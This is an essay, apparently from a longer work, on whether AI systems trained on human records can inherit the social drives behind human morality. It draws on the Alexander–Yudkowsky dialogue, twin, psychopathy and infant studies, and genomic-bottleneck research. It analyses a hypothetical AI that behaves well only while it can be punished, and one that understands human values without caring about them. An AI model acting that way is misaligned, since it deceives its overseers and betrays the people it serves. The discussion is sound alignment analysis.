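# Evolved social drives and AI training: what human data can and cannot pass on

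## The argument and the terms it needs

Social drives are innate reactions that make some social situations rewarding or unpleasant in themselves. For example, most people feel distress when someone near them is in pain, and most want others to think well of them, without being taught to. These drives evolved by natural selection, and part of human morality seems to depend on them. Today's AI systems learn mainly from records of what people have written and done. These records include many descriptions of the drives, but not the brain circuits that produce them. Whether a system can acquire human-like values from such records is an open question in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue.

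Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, put the question to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in an online chat published as *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI Goals* (2023). He began with a story psychologists tell about a child whose parents punish them for stealing. The child could conclude "don't steal" or "don't get caught stealing". A few people, including sociopaths, learn only to avoid getting caught. Most also develop some real aversion to stealing, which later broadens into ethics, and at least a few of them would stay ethical even with absolute power.

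Alexander suggested that an AI might not learn the lesson as children do, because evolution has perhaps given people "priors to interpret reward/punishment in a moralistic and internalized way". If so, a system without those priors would take the lesson superficially and behave well only for as long as someone could punish it. Yudkowsky replied that this does go wrong, along with several other things, and that having a few of them go as they do in children would not save anyone.

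### Some terms from machine learning

Current AI models are neural networks, layers of simple connected units in which numbers called parameters set the strength of each connection. *Training data* are the recorded examples from which a model learns, such as captioned photographs for a system that describes pictures. *Gradient descent* is the procedure that adjusts all the parameters in small steps to reduce the model's error. Suppose a language model gives "mat" a low probability after "the cat sat on the", and the real text continues with "mat". The procedure computes which direction of change in each parameter would have made "mat" more likely, and shifts each one slightly that way. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L is the error and η is the step size.

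*Pretraining* is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict human text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models process billions or trillions of examples during this stage, over weeks or months. Pretraining is a form of *imitation learning*, or learning to act by copying recorded behaviour. A simpler example is a driving system that learns to steer from recordings of human drivers.

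*Reinforcement learning* is learning to act by trial and error, guided by a reward signal. A program that learns Pac-Man this way starts by moving almost at random and comes to repeat whatever raised its score. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns the reward, such as points for each dot eaten. Developers of chatbots use reinforcement learning after pretraining, often rewarding answers that human raters prefer. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on models of the brain, describes the brain's innate drives as roughly equivalent to a reward function. In his account, eating when hungry counts as good, pain counts as bad, and the social drives that lead to compassion or a sense of fairness belong to the same system.

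The remaining term is *inductive bias*, which is what makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the data. Someone who reads 2, 4, 6 expects 8, although endlessly many other rules fit those three numbers. Similarly, the young thief could learn either "don't steal" or "don't get caught stealing", because both fit every occasion on which the parents found out. The two rules differ only when nobody could find out, and then there is no punishment. An internalised norm is a rule that someone follows for its own sake, even when nobody could find out. So Alexander was asking whether evolution has given people an inductive bias towards internalised norms, and whether an AI would lack it.

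### Two learning processes in a person, one in an AI

Two separate learning processes help explain why a child stops stealing after being punished. One is natural selection, which works on the genome over generations. A mutation slightly changes how a brain grows, and it spreads if its carriers leave more descendants. Yudkowsky estimates that even a fairly good mutation takes hundreds or thousands of generations to become standard, and that the wiring instructions accumulated this way total only about 7.5 megabytes. The other process is learning within a single lifetime, in which a brain that already has drives and learning rules changes its connections in response to experience. The parents' punishment acts only on this second process. If an inherited bias determines how the child responds to the punishment, selection produced that bias earlier.

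Alexander asked whether an engineer could take a network the size of a brain, give it the same "structural parameters", feed it what a child experiences, and get "don't steal". He expected the answer to be yes, maybe even tautologically, while Yudkowsky thought it was obviously no. After rereading the exchange, Alexander decided that he had conflated evolution and childhood, which are different algorithms operating at different times, whereas in an AI one algorithm does both jobs in one step. Gradient descent typically starts from random parameters, and everything from grammar to any inclination towards honesty has to come from the same long series of small corrections. Those corrections are also far more direct than selection. A commenter on the dialogue likened selection to changing a house's blueprint, and gradient descent to standing in the house and directing the repairs.

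Several readers thought Alexander had conceded too early, and they had a point. One said the right answer was "tautologically yes", provided that the structural parameters include the learning algorithm and the network's starting state. Evolution can affect a child only through what the child starts with, so if that starting point is copied exactly, the history behind it makes no further difference. Other commenters objected that engineers do for an AI much of what selection did for the brain. Byrnes makes the same comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, where the genome corresponds to the program code, lifetime learning to training, and evolution to the engineers who write the code.

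One process, training, still shapes most of what a language model does, but for a narrower reason than Alexander gave. The engineers' code is general-purpose. It contains a method for learning from text but nothing about other people's pain or esteem, so any concern a model has with these must come from training.

| | In a person | In a current language model |
|---|---|---|
| Learning method | Selection, through the genome | Engineers, through the code |
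| What counts as good or bad during learning | Innate drives | Prediction error in pretraining, then human ratings and automatic checks |
| Knowledge, language, habits | Learning within a lifetime | Gradient descent |
| A bias towards internalised norms | Perhaps selection, together with experience | Gradient descent, if anything |

People and models differ most in the row on what counts as good or bad. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* suggests that researchers also know least about this row. It says AI research has largely mastered architectures and learning rules but has hardly explored training signals, and that the brain probably has many specialised ones.

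### The detached lever

Yudkowsky made the core of the case earlier, in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008), against people who proposed to make an AI kind by raising it in a kind family. The title comes from a television story he had heard second-hand, in which the heroes pry the control lever off an alien ship that can fly straight through asteroids and install it in their own ship, where it works. Yudkowsky compares a loving upbringing to that lever. He argues that it works on children because of machinery inside them, which people overlook because every child has it, while upbringings visibly vary.

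Yudkowsky's main example is an animal that grows thicker fur in the cold. It needs more innate machinery than an animal that grows thick fur in all weathers, because it needs a temperature sensor and a connection from that sensor to the means of growing fur. A casual observer credits the cold, but another species in the same cold might grow no extra fur. Yudkowsky treats absorbing culture as a response of this type. Children who grow up hearing a jumble of half-languages go on to speak a creole with a proper grammar, adding structure that was missing from what they heard. He concluded that programming an AI to be kind unconditionally would be easier than programming one that becomes kind if its parents are.

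Part of this argument is outdated. In 2008 Yudkowsky pictured programmers writing an AI's reactions line by line, so that every conditional response would take extra work. But a general learning algorithm picks up many responses to its surroundings that nobody programmed individually. A language model learns Swahili from Swahili text and Finnish from Finnish text, without special machinery for either. The point about *which* response a learner gives still holds. Pretraining a language model on a million kind sentences makes it better at predicting kind sentences, but it takes a further argument to show that the model becomes kind. Newer proposals along these lines need that argument too. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) suggests letting an agent's experience among humans shape how it resolves conflicts between its objectives, instead of prescribing every trade-off. How well that works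 will depend on what there is in the agent for the experience to act on.

### Knowing what people value and caring about it

Predicting kind sentences well requires knowing a good deal about kindness, but knowing what people value is different from caring about it. A swindler may know precisely what an elderly client loves and fears, and use that knowledge to empty the client's account. A system knows what people value if it can describe or predict it, and cares if those values guide what it does, including when it would gain by ignoring them and no one would notice.

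The difference between understanding human values and caring about them is central to a long-running dispute about MIRI's record, which Matthew Barnett describes in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. MIRI's critics recall Yudkowsky's old fable of a genie that, asked to get your mother out of a building, throws her out of it. They say that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, turned out to understand common sense quite easily, so MIRI should revise its views. MIRI's side replies that the hard part was always getting an AI to care about human values. In 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the fable, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, insisting that it is about what one would have to get a superintelligence to want, not what it could understand. Whoever is right about the history, a chatbot's fluent moral talk can settle only whether it understands human values, not whether it cares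 about them.

In *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares give the example of an AI that imitates a drunk person without becoming drunk. The example is a little too convenient, because drunkenness is a chemical state, which nobody expects a description to pass on. A value may consist largely of a stable pattern of choices, and a system that copies enough of those choices might acquire the pattern too.

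### The argument in five steps

The full argument is implicit in Yudkowsky's side of the chat. Laid out, it runs:

1. Part of human morality depends on innate social drives.
2. These drives shape what a person learns from experience, so that learners with different drives can take different lessons from the same events.
3. Neither the drives nor the selection that produced them is in the training data.
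4. Training on the data does not recreate the drives.
5. So data alone will not give an AI human-like values.

Premises 1 and 2 are empirical claims about people, and premise 4 is an empirical claim about AI training. Premise 3 is hardly in dispute, since a diary can record that its author felt ashamed but doesn't contain the brain circuit that produced the shame.

Premise 4 is the most disputed. Yudkowsky and Soares defend it in *Human Values Are Contingent*. They guess that sympathy arose because our ancestors could predict one another by using their own, similar brains as a model, and felt a little of the other's pain as a by-product. A network trained by gradient descent has no human-like brain to reuse, so it must build its model of people from scratch. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025), which traces morality back to mammals' care for their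 offspring, also denies that human feedback on language models can produce a truly moral AI. By contrast, *Against Coercion* (2026) describes "Pattern Absorption", in which an AI learns moral regularities that evolution has left in human data. These are all arguments from principle. Evidence of how trained models behave out of distribution, meaning in situations unlike those in their training, would be more informative.

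In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen (2026) accepts that language models have no drives of their own, only "acquired preferences" as opposed to the "inherent values" of living things. Yet he thinks they absorb human values from text, and he finds their lack of drives reassuring because natural selection also produced the appetite for dominance. His position exposes a gap between premise 4 and the conclusion, since people may need social drives to become moral even if some other learners do not. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that robot arms work without blood, to show that an AI need not share human machinery, but the example also shows that different machinery can do the same job. The conclusion therefore follows only if nothing else in training does what social drives do in people.

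In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes makes a good argument for premise 2. He holds that a learned desire persists only if it captures a lasting pattern in the reward function, because otherwise the brain soon unlearns it. For example, parents stop punishing a child for stealing once the child leaves home, so an aversion to stealing that lasts into adulthood needs some innate support. This argument depends on a brain that never stops learning, and it applies poorly to language models. As Heylighen notes, their parameters stay frozen after training, so a habit from training can persist with no reward to sustain it.

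Alexander also offered an account of the child that needs no evolved moral bias. In it, a five-year-old tries both rules, is too clumsy to get away with anything, settles on "never steal" and does not reconsider. Yudkowsky answered with the Soviet failure to raise selfless New Humans and with the Wason selection task, in which people must choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. People do badly with "if a card shows an even number, its other face is red" and much better with "if you are drinking alcohol, you must be over 18". The usual explanation is that people have an innate detector for cheats. Commenters on the dialogue thought that familiar content explained the result just as well. One of them gave the task to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model of the time. The model failed the standard version in all ten trials and solved a version about hands on hot stoves in nine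 of ten. Nobody cheats in the stove version, and the model had not evolved to catch cheats. The test weakens the Wason task as evidence for innate social machinery, although ten trials is a small sample and the model had learned from the writing of people who may well have such a detector.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further, arguing that distinctively human ways of thinking are "cognitive gadgets", which people assemble from old inherited parts through social interaction, under cultural selection. Morality, in her view, may have no specialised mechanism. If she is right, Premise 1 holds only for the inherited parts, and how strongly it supports the argument depends on how much of morality those parts account for.

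## How much of human morality is innate

Heyes accepts that people inherit some of the parts they build their morality from. Premise 1 requires only that social drives are among those parts, not that moral rules are in the genome. In *Innateness in Mind*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers defines an innate feature of the mind as one that people do not learn. Such a feature can still change. Babies dislike bitter tastes from the start, for example, but many adults enjoy coffee.

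Carruthers looks for three kinds of evidence that something is innate: natural selection would plausibly have favoured it, it develops reliably in very different surroundings, and it appears in infancy, before children have had much chance to learn it. These count most together, since each can have other explanations. For morality, the case from natural selection is the easiest to make.

### Why selection could favour caring about others

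A gene that makes its carriers help relatives can spread even when helping leaves the carriers with fewer offspring, because relatives often carry copies of the same gene. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when this happens. Under Hamilton's rule, the gene spreads when *rb > c*, where *c* is the number of expected offspring the helper loses, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is 1/2 and for first cousins 1/8. Suppose that sharing food reduces the helper's expected offspring by 0.2 and increases the recipient's by 0.6. Selection then favours sharing between siblings, for whom *rb* is 0.3, but works against sharing between cousins, for whom it is only 0.075.

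Animals can favour their kin just by feeling protective of whoever they grew up with, without calculating relatedness. In *Psychopathy to Altruism*, a review of the biology of selfish and selfless behaviour, Sonne and Gash (2018) cite extensive evidence that animals favour their kin. They add that this preference may depend more on time spent together than on relatedness itself, which would help explain why people also make sacrifices for close friends.

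Robert Trivers extended the idea to unrelated individuals in 1971 with his theory of reciprocal altruism. Suppose two animals can help each other, and after each round they meet again with probability *w*. Each act of help lowers the helper's fitness by *c* and raises the recipient's by *b*. Among animals that help whoever helped them last time, a cheat gains once and then gets nothing, so cheating brings no advantage as long as *wb > c*. If *c* is 2 and *b* is 5, the chance of meeting again must be above 40%. Trivers suggested that several emotions evolved to regulate such exchanges. Sympathy prompts people to help, gratitude to repay, guilt to make amends, and moral anger to punish cheats.

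These models show that social drives could have been advantageous, but an intelligent animal without any sympathy might also work out that it benefits from helping a regular partner. In a discussion with Alexander about why people have morals at all, Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect feelings instead of calculation. Our ancestors did not know what led to more descendants, and a mutation that makes an animal dislike rotten food is much more likely to arise than one that makes it both want descendants and understand how rotten food affects their number. The same reasoning applies to friendship and guilt.

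### What twin studies measure

Researchers study twins to look for genetic influence in living people. Identical twins share nearly all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. Both kinds usually grow up in one home, so if identical twins are more alike in a trait than fraternal twins, researchers attribute the difference to genes. The simplest estimate of heritability is twice the difference between the trait's correlations in the two kinds of twins, *h² = 2(r_MZ − r_DZ)*, where MZ means identical and DZ means fraternal. If empathy scores correlate at 0.5 in identical twins and 0.3 in fraternal twins, heritability is 0.4, meaning that genetic differences account for 40% of the variation in scores.

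Lior Abramson and colleagues pooled the twin studies of empathy in 2020 and estimated heritability at about 48% for emotional empathy (sharing what others feel) and about 27% for cognitive empathy (working out what they feel). In a 2005 study by Essi Viding and colleagues, teachers rated nearly 3,700 pairs of seven-year-old twins for callous-unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt or concern for others. Genes accounted for about two thirds of the difference between the most callous children and the rest, and the shared home for almost none of it. Among children with serious behaviour problems, the heritability of those problems was 81% for those who were also callous and 30% for those who were not.

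In 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used heritability studies to argue against shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner had published a few weeks earlier. According to shard theory, people are born with a few crude rewards, such as the taste of sugar, and these rewards teach them values in the form of habits of choice that become active in particular situations. Miller called this a relatively blank-slate view. He cited studies that found political values to be about 40% heritable, and others that found moral intuitions, religiosity and attitudes to dishonesty to be heritable. He also noted that heritability often rises with age, as it does for helpful behaviour between the ages of two and seven. He argued that it should fall if genes only set up some rewards before birth and people learned their values from experience.

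Turner had already answered a similar objection by pointing out that mathematical skill is also heritable. Evolution can hardly have hard-coded mathematics, since early humans on the savannah didn't need it. Genes might instead affect how well certain brain areas learn, and people might later use those areas for mathematics. Moral values could be heritable in the same indirect way.

Turner's reply is sound, because heritability only describes differences between people. Genes give nearly everyone two eyes, but the number of eyes has a heritability close to zero, because most people who have fewer lost one through injury or disease. The philosopher Ned Block pointed out that the reverse also happens. When only women wore earrings in the United States, wearing them was highly heritable because it depended on a person's chromosomes, even though the custom was learned. So a social drive that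 everyone had to the same degree would have no heritability, and a value that people learn entirely from others could be highly heritable. The figure for emotional empathy is also unremarkable, since a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins found an average heritability of 49%.

Byrnes, who takes twin studies seriously, explained the rise with age in a reply to Miller. People with different innate rewards take time to find the friends, ideas and ways of life that suit them. A sheltered child inclined towards authoritarianism may never have heard an authoritarian argument, but by adulthood they have probably heard one and found it appealing. Miller's evidence is therefore compatible with people learning their values under the guidance of innate rewards. It counts against the idea that parents can mould their children's values as they please. It is much weaker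 evidence about culture as a whole, because both twins in a pair normally grow up in the same one. It also cannot settle Turner's further claim that the genome has no direct access to learned concepts, which is about how brains develop.

### People who know the rules and seem unmoved by them

Psychopathy offers a way to separate moral knowledge from moral concern. *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) compared 14 psychopathic offenders with 23 other offenders from the same Dutch forensic hospital and 35 men without convictions. Each man said whether he would take the action described in each of 21 dilemmas, which weighed harm to someone against a larger benefit. The harm was impersonal in seven dilemmas, such as flipping a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five, and personal in the other 14, such as pushing a man off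 a footbridge to stop the trolley.

Psychopathic offenders and two comparison groups all accepted impersonal harm more often than personal harm, and the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.81). In a standard stress test, levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose in the comparison groups but did not rise significantly in the psychopathic offenders. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths understand the difference between right and wrong but do not care about it.

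That conclusion is stronger than the data. Fourteen men are too few to show that two groups judge alike, and in four of the dilemmas the psychopathic offenders accepted the harm 20 to 40 percentage points more often than the others. Earlier studies by James Blair also suggested a difference in judgment, because psychopaths tended to treat breaches of morality and of convention alike, so that hitting a waiter was no more forbidden than wearing pyjamas to a restaurant. The dilemmas also didn't measure whether the men cared. The researchers inferred that from the men's crimes, clinical assessments and flat reactions to stress. But weak reactions to stress in general are not the same as indifference to other people's pain, and psychopaths often have poor self-control too. The study makes it plausible that someone can have ordinary moral knowledge and still behave terribly, but it doesn't show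 that what they lack is a social drive.

Evidence from early brain damage suggests that moral knowledge itself may depend on innate brain structures. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults whose prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead, had been damaged before they were 16 months old. They had normal basic mental abilities and had grown up in stable homes with siblings who behaved normally, but both lied, stole and attacked others, and showed little guilt. They also reasoned about moral dilemmas at the level of young children. People who suffer similar damage as adults also behave badly, but they can usually still explain what the right thing to do is.

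So the same upbringing had very different effects on different brains, as premise 2 predicts. But there were only two patients, and they also learned poorly from the consequences of their choices in a card game played for money. The damage may have disrupted learning from punishment of any kind, and their moral trouble would then be one symptom among several.

### Infants who watch helpers and hinderers

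If babies a few months old already prefer kindness, they can hardly have learned it from teaching. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that struggled to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the infants could then reach for either character, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper. The experiment became well known as evidence that people are born with some moral sense.

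Other laboratories have had trouble repeating this result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, took detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure and tested 32 infants with animated videos. Sixteen reached for the helper. Lucca and colleagues (2025), in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, reported the largest attempt, ManyBabies 4, in which 37 laboratories used the hill scene with more than 500 infants. About half of the infants chose the helper, as expected by chance. The team took this as evidence against the preference in the hill scene, and suggested that the effect is weaker than people had thought, develops later or does not exist.

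In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), including Hamlin and Lucca, are more cautious about what the failure means. They write that it was hard to tell whether the problem lay in the phenomenon, the method, or something else, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. A larger sample makes an average more precise, but it can't turn a poor measure of what babies think into a good one. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) does report a success, using a scene about a ball instead of a hill and measuring looking instead of reaching. The paper suggests that the ball scene may produce a larger effect and that looking may be a less noisy measure than a single grab. The same infants had difficulty judging characters who helped on one occasion and hindered on another.

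Even a solid result would leave the babies' motives unclear. A baby might prefer a helper because helpers make useful companions, without any concern for the climber. For now, the infant studies add little to the case for premise 1.

### Detecting cheats

Yudkowsky's evidence against the blank slate included the Wason selection task, but people might do well with the drinking rule only because it is familiar. In 1989, Leda Cosmides tried to exclude this explanation with an unfamiliar rule about an invented tribe, in which a man may eat cassava root only if he has a tattoo on his face. Most people still picked the right cards. They did much worse with an equally odd rule that stated a fact and involved no benefit to be earned. When Cosmides reversed the order of the rule's two parts, many people still looked for men who took the benefit without meeting the condition, even though the logically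 correct cards were now different.

Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had proposed instead that people learn a general scheme for permissions from everyday life and can apply it to any rule of the form "you may do this only if you do that". Safety rules, such as wearing gloves when handling chemicals, also make the task easier for people, as the hot-stove rule did for the language model. Dan Sperber and his colleagues made even purely factual rules easy by telling stories that readily brought to mind the cases that would break the rule. More than half of their subjects solved some of these versions.

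Cosmides and her collaborators replied with evidence from a patient who had damage to the limbic system, a set of brain structures involved in emotion. He solved about 70% of the problems about safety but only about 39% of those about social exchange. This suggests that the adult brain handles the two separately, but it doesn't show that either skill is innate. Brain damage can also destroy the ability to read while leaving speech intact, even though reading is learned.

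The debate also matters less to premise 1 than Yudkowsky implies, because spotting cheats is a reasoning skill, and someone could have it without any of the drives that make most people uncomfortable about cheating.

### Whether children hear enough to learn morality

Moral nativists hold that people are born with something specifically moral. John Mikhail models his version on Noam Chomsky's theory of language. People quickly agree that one may divert the trolley but may not push the man, yet few can state a principle that separates the cases. Mikhail thinks they apply unconscious rules, such as one against using harm to a person as a means. Because no one teaches children these rules, he infers that part of the system is innate. Susan Dwyer makes a similar argument from the distinction that psychopaths in Blair's studies seemed to miss. By about the age of four, children say that hitting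 would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking out of turn would then be fine. Parents rarely explain this difference, and they scold children for both. Richard Joyce argues that evolution favoured moral judgement itself, because someone who thinks cheating is *wrong* resists temptation better than someone who merely thinks it unwise.

The strength of the argument from scarce teaching depends on how much teaching children receive. The psychologist Martin Hoffman estimated that parents try to change a young child's behaviour every six to nine minutes, or about 15,000 times a year. Jesse Prinz, who thinks that people build morality from general capacities such as emotion, memory and imitation, adds that parents tend to talk about the other child's pain when their child hits someone, but tend to cite the rule when their child breaches manners.

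Shaun Nichols and his colleagues have shown how a general learner could extract a precise rule from a few examples. Suppose a child hears about five forbidden acts, all of which involve doing damage. One possible rule forbids only doing damage. A broader rule also forbids failing to prevent it, and covers twice as many cases. If the broader rule were correct and the examples were drawn at random from everything it forbids, the chance that all five would involve doing damage would be (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. Under the narrow rule, all five would be certain to involve doing damage, so a learner without any moral knowledge should come to prefer the narrow rule.

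By this arithmetic, Alexander's young thief should infer "don't get caught stealing" rather than "don't steal". The parents punished only thefts they had discovered, and the narrower rule covers only those, so it fits the examples more tightly. To learn "don't steal" instead, the child must either realise that parents can't punish thefts they never find out about or take the rule from their words, since parents usually say "don't steal". Neither route requires an innate moral bias. But these routes explain only how the child comes to know the rule, and a child who knows it may still not mind breaking it.

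Nichols and Prinz deny that moral rules are innate, but both connect moral judgement to emotion. Prinz builds moral judgements out of emotions, while Nichols thinks that rules against hurting people have a special force because people already find others' suffering upsetting. Nichols's account relies on the sort of reaction that premise 1 describes, so someone can reject Mikhail's theory entirely and still accept premise 1.

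### How much culture changes

Sonne and Gash collect evidence that upbringing strongly affects how much people help each other. They cite a 1975 study of six cultures by Beatrice and John Whiting, in which 100% of the Kenyan children but only 8% of the American ones scored above the median for altruism across all six. Children helped more in cultures where mothers contributed to the family's income and children had regular chores. Sonne and Gash also report an estimate that culture influences altruism more than ten times as strongly as genes do at the level of whole populations.

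Like heritability, this estimate describes only differences. If Kenyan and American children share a drive to relieve distress, comparing them will not reveal it, however much their cultures affect how they act on it.

A reader of Byrnes's work on AI motivation used history to argue that people learn much of the morality that matters most for AI. For most of history, the reader argued, people lived beside slaves and saw them suffer without objecting morally, so innate compassion can't have had much effect. The reader added that utilitarian concern for distant strangers dates from the last few centuries, and that some people now feel it deeply because they encountered the idea often enough. The reader also preferred this learned morality to the innate kind, which is a separate question from how much morality is innate.

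The history is somewhat overstated. Aristotle argued against people who thought slavery was contrary to nature, Gregory of Nyssa condemned it in the fourth century, and the Chinese philosopher Mozi taught impartial care for everyone more than two thousand years ago. The main point still holds, because most people in slaveholding societies had presumably inherited the same drives as people today, and those drives did not stop them from accepting slavery. Opinion later turned against slavery for reasons other than genetic change.

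Byrnes replied that culture has to appeal to something people find motivating. Ideologies draw on different mixtures of compassion, spite, justice and the wish for power, but no one campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves, because no one cares about that. In his view, compassion needs explaining because indifference is the default for any learner. He also thinks that people absorb culture largely because they want to, especially from people they admire and want to resemble. A language model needs no such motive to learn from text. Byrnes's reply explains well why abolitionists described the suffering of slaves instead of relying on abstract argument alone. However, it is hard to test, because almost any successful movement will appeal to some human motive.

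Yudkowsky treats the Soviet failure to raise selfless New Humans as an experiment that refuted the view of people as products of reward and punishment. He called this his "facile answer", and it is weak evidence because there was no comparison group and the state never controlled most of what children experienced at home or among friends. More importantly, daily life often rewarded the opposite of what schools taught. When goods were scarce, people benefited from taking things from work and trading favours. A person with no innate drives, shaped only by rewards, would have learned to do the same.

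If the Soviet failure reveals something innate, it may be self-interest and loyalty to one's family, as Hamilton's rule would predict. That would be evidence against the blank slate, but it would not show that sympathy or a sense of fairness is innate.

### Drives, rules and ways of learning

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "morality is innate" as a single claim. The claim about innate drives has the best support, partly because of evidence from animals. Sonne and Gash report that prairie voles need receptors for the hormone vasopressin in a particular part of the brain to form lasting pairs. These receptors activate the reward system during mating, which makes a social bond rewarding in itself. The human evidence is less direct. Nasal sprays of oxytocin, a related hormone, increased trust and empathy in some experiments, but trials for the social difficulties of autism have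 had mixed results. Still, parental care in mammals, emotional empathy and the effects of early brain damage all fit the view that people inherit some concern for others. This evidence doesn't show how many social drives there are or exactly what triggers them.

There is much less evidence for innate moral *rules*. General learning can explain a good deal of what Mikhail and Dwyer attribute to them, and the experiment that seemed to find moral preferences before any teaching has not held up well. Yudkowsky, who does not defend such rules, told Alexander that people inherit something closer to a parts list, or an internal language in which their morality can be written, along with many other things.

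Some ways of learning are themselves innate. A Saharan desert ant has to learn where its nest is, but it does so using a specialised innate system that adds up each turn and distance so the ant can walk straight home. Carruthers thinks that people have specialised systems for learning from their culture, including emotional ones that let them pick up its values quickly. If he is right, the contrast between innate and learned morality is partly false, because people inherit the means of learning morality.

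Alexander's bias towards internalised norms would be a way of learning in this sense, but nobody has tested it directly. Twin studies, moral dilemmas and infant experiments don't compare whether a child punished for stealing learns not to steal or only not to get caught. A direct test would have to follow children who received the same punishments and see what they did when they were sure no one could find out. Yudkowsky suspects that people have an imperfect "unless I get caught" clause, since children keep testing what they can get away with.

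## How a small genome can build social drives

If people inherit social drives, the instructions for building them have to fit in the genome, next to the instructions for the rest of the body. In the chat between Alexander and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky estimated how much room there is. The genome is a string of about 3 billion base pairs, and each one can take four forms. Picking one of four options takes two bits, so the whole string holds 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Yudkowsky supposed that 90% of this is junk, which leaves 75 megabytes, and that a tenth of the remainder deals with wiring the brain. That gives 7.5 megabytes, or 60 million bits, for about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons:

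6 × 10⁷ bits ÷ 10¹⁴ synapses = 6 × 10⁻⁷ bits per synapse

This is a little over half a bit for every million synapses.

The 750-megabyte figure is well established, but the next two steps are guesses. Biologists disagree about how much DNA is junk. Comparisons between species suggest that selection preserves roughly a tenth of the genome, which agrees with Yudkowsky's estimate. In 2012 the ENCODE project, which counted any stretch of DNA with measurable biochemical activity, put the figure at 80%. Nobody has measured the share that wires the brain, and it may not have a definite value, since many genes help to build both the brain and other organs. *The Genomic Code* (2024) describes the genome as a compressed model that generates the organism through a network of interacting genes. In such a network, no separate stretch of DNA holds the brain's wiring plan.

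The conclusion hardly depends on the guesses. Even if all 750 megabytes went into wiring, there would be only 60 bits for every million synapses, far too few to list the connections. But instructions can specify a brain without listing its connections, and 7.5 megabytes is a lot of room for them, enough to hold the plain text of about a dozen novels. The estimate therefore doesn't show that social drives are simple.

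### Rules instead of a list

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). He calculated how much information a full list of the brain's connections would need. Naming one neuron out of 100 billion takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so a list of 10¹⁴ connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about half a million times what the genome can hold, which Zador rounds up to six orders of magnitude. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so its genome has ample room to list them all.

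Larger animals must therefore inherit rules for wiring. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can lay out a grid of any size. Real rules are more elaborate and depend on things like chemical markers on cell surfaces, but they can produce surprisingly specific behaviour. In Zador's best example, closely related species of deer mouse dig burrows with different tunnel lengths and layouts, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see them. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds that human foetuses react to face-like shapes in the womb.

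Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how far such compression can go in artificial networks. A network with 636,010 parameters was trained to recognise handwritten digits, and a much smaller network acted as its genome. Each neuron in the large network had a label of ten binary digits, and the small network computed the strength of the connection between any two neurons from their labels. The team trained the large network for a while, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections. The small network's output became the large network's starting point for the next round, and the team repeated this process 500 times.

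A genome of 1,973 parameters, 322 times smaller than the network it built, gave that network 94% accuracy before it had any training of its own. Guessing would give 10%, and ordinary training gives 98%. In the video game BeamRider, networks played almost perfectly from the start even with about 3,500-fold compression. Compression also seemed to favour sensible solutions. Simulated cheetahs that learned without it often moved by tumbling or sliding on their backs, while those that started from a compressed genome ran normally.

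The experiment isn't a realistic model of evolution. Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent throughout, and what one generation learned passed directly into the next one's genome, which doesn't happen in animals. The compressed digit network was also slightly slower than a random one at learning to recognise clothes. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass that comes closer to biology. They used an evolutionary search to adjust only how likely different types of cell were to connect, and got networks with some innate ability to control movement.

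In the latest test, which concerns memory, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, trained networks of repeated modules to report whether the last *n* digits in a stream of ones and zeros added up to an odd or an even number, for every *n* up to 40. Each new module added more parameters when the connections between modules were trained directly, but the number of trained parameters stayed almost constant when a small generator network produced those connections. With smaller modules, the generated networks also withstood random damage better. However, the generator produced only the connections between modules, and ordinary training set the rest.

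Together these results make it plausible that a few rules can pass on a working skill. Social drives pose an extra difficulty. In the digit network, every neuron has a label from the start and the same pixel always feeds the same neuron, but a person's idea of "my friend is in pain" forms after birth, in neurons that no one could identify in advance.

### Concepts without an address

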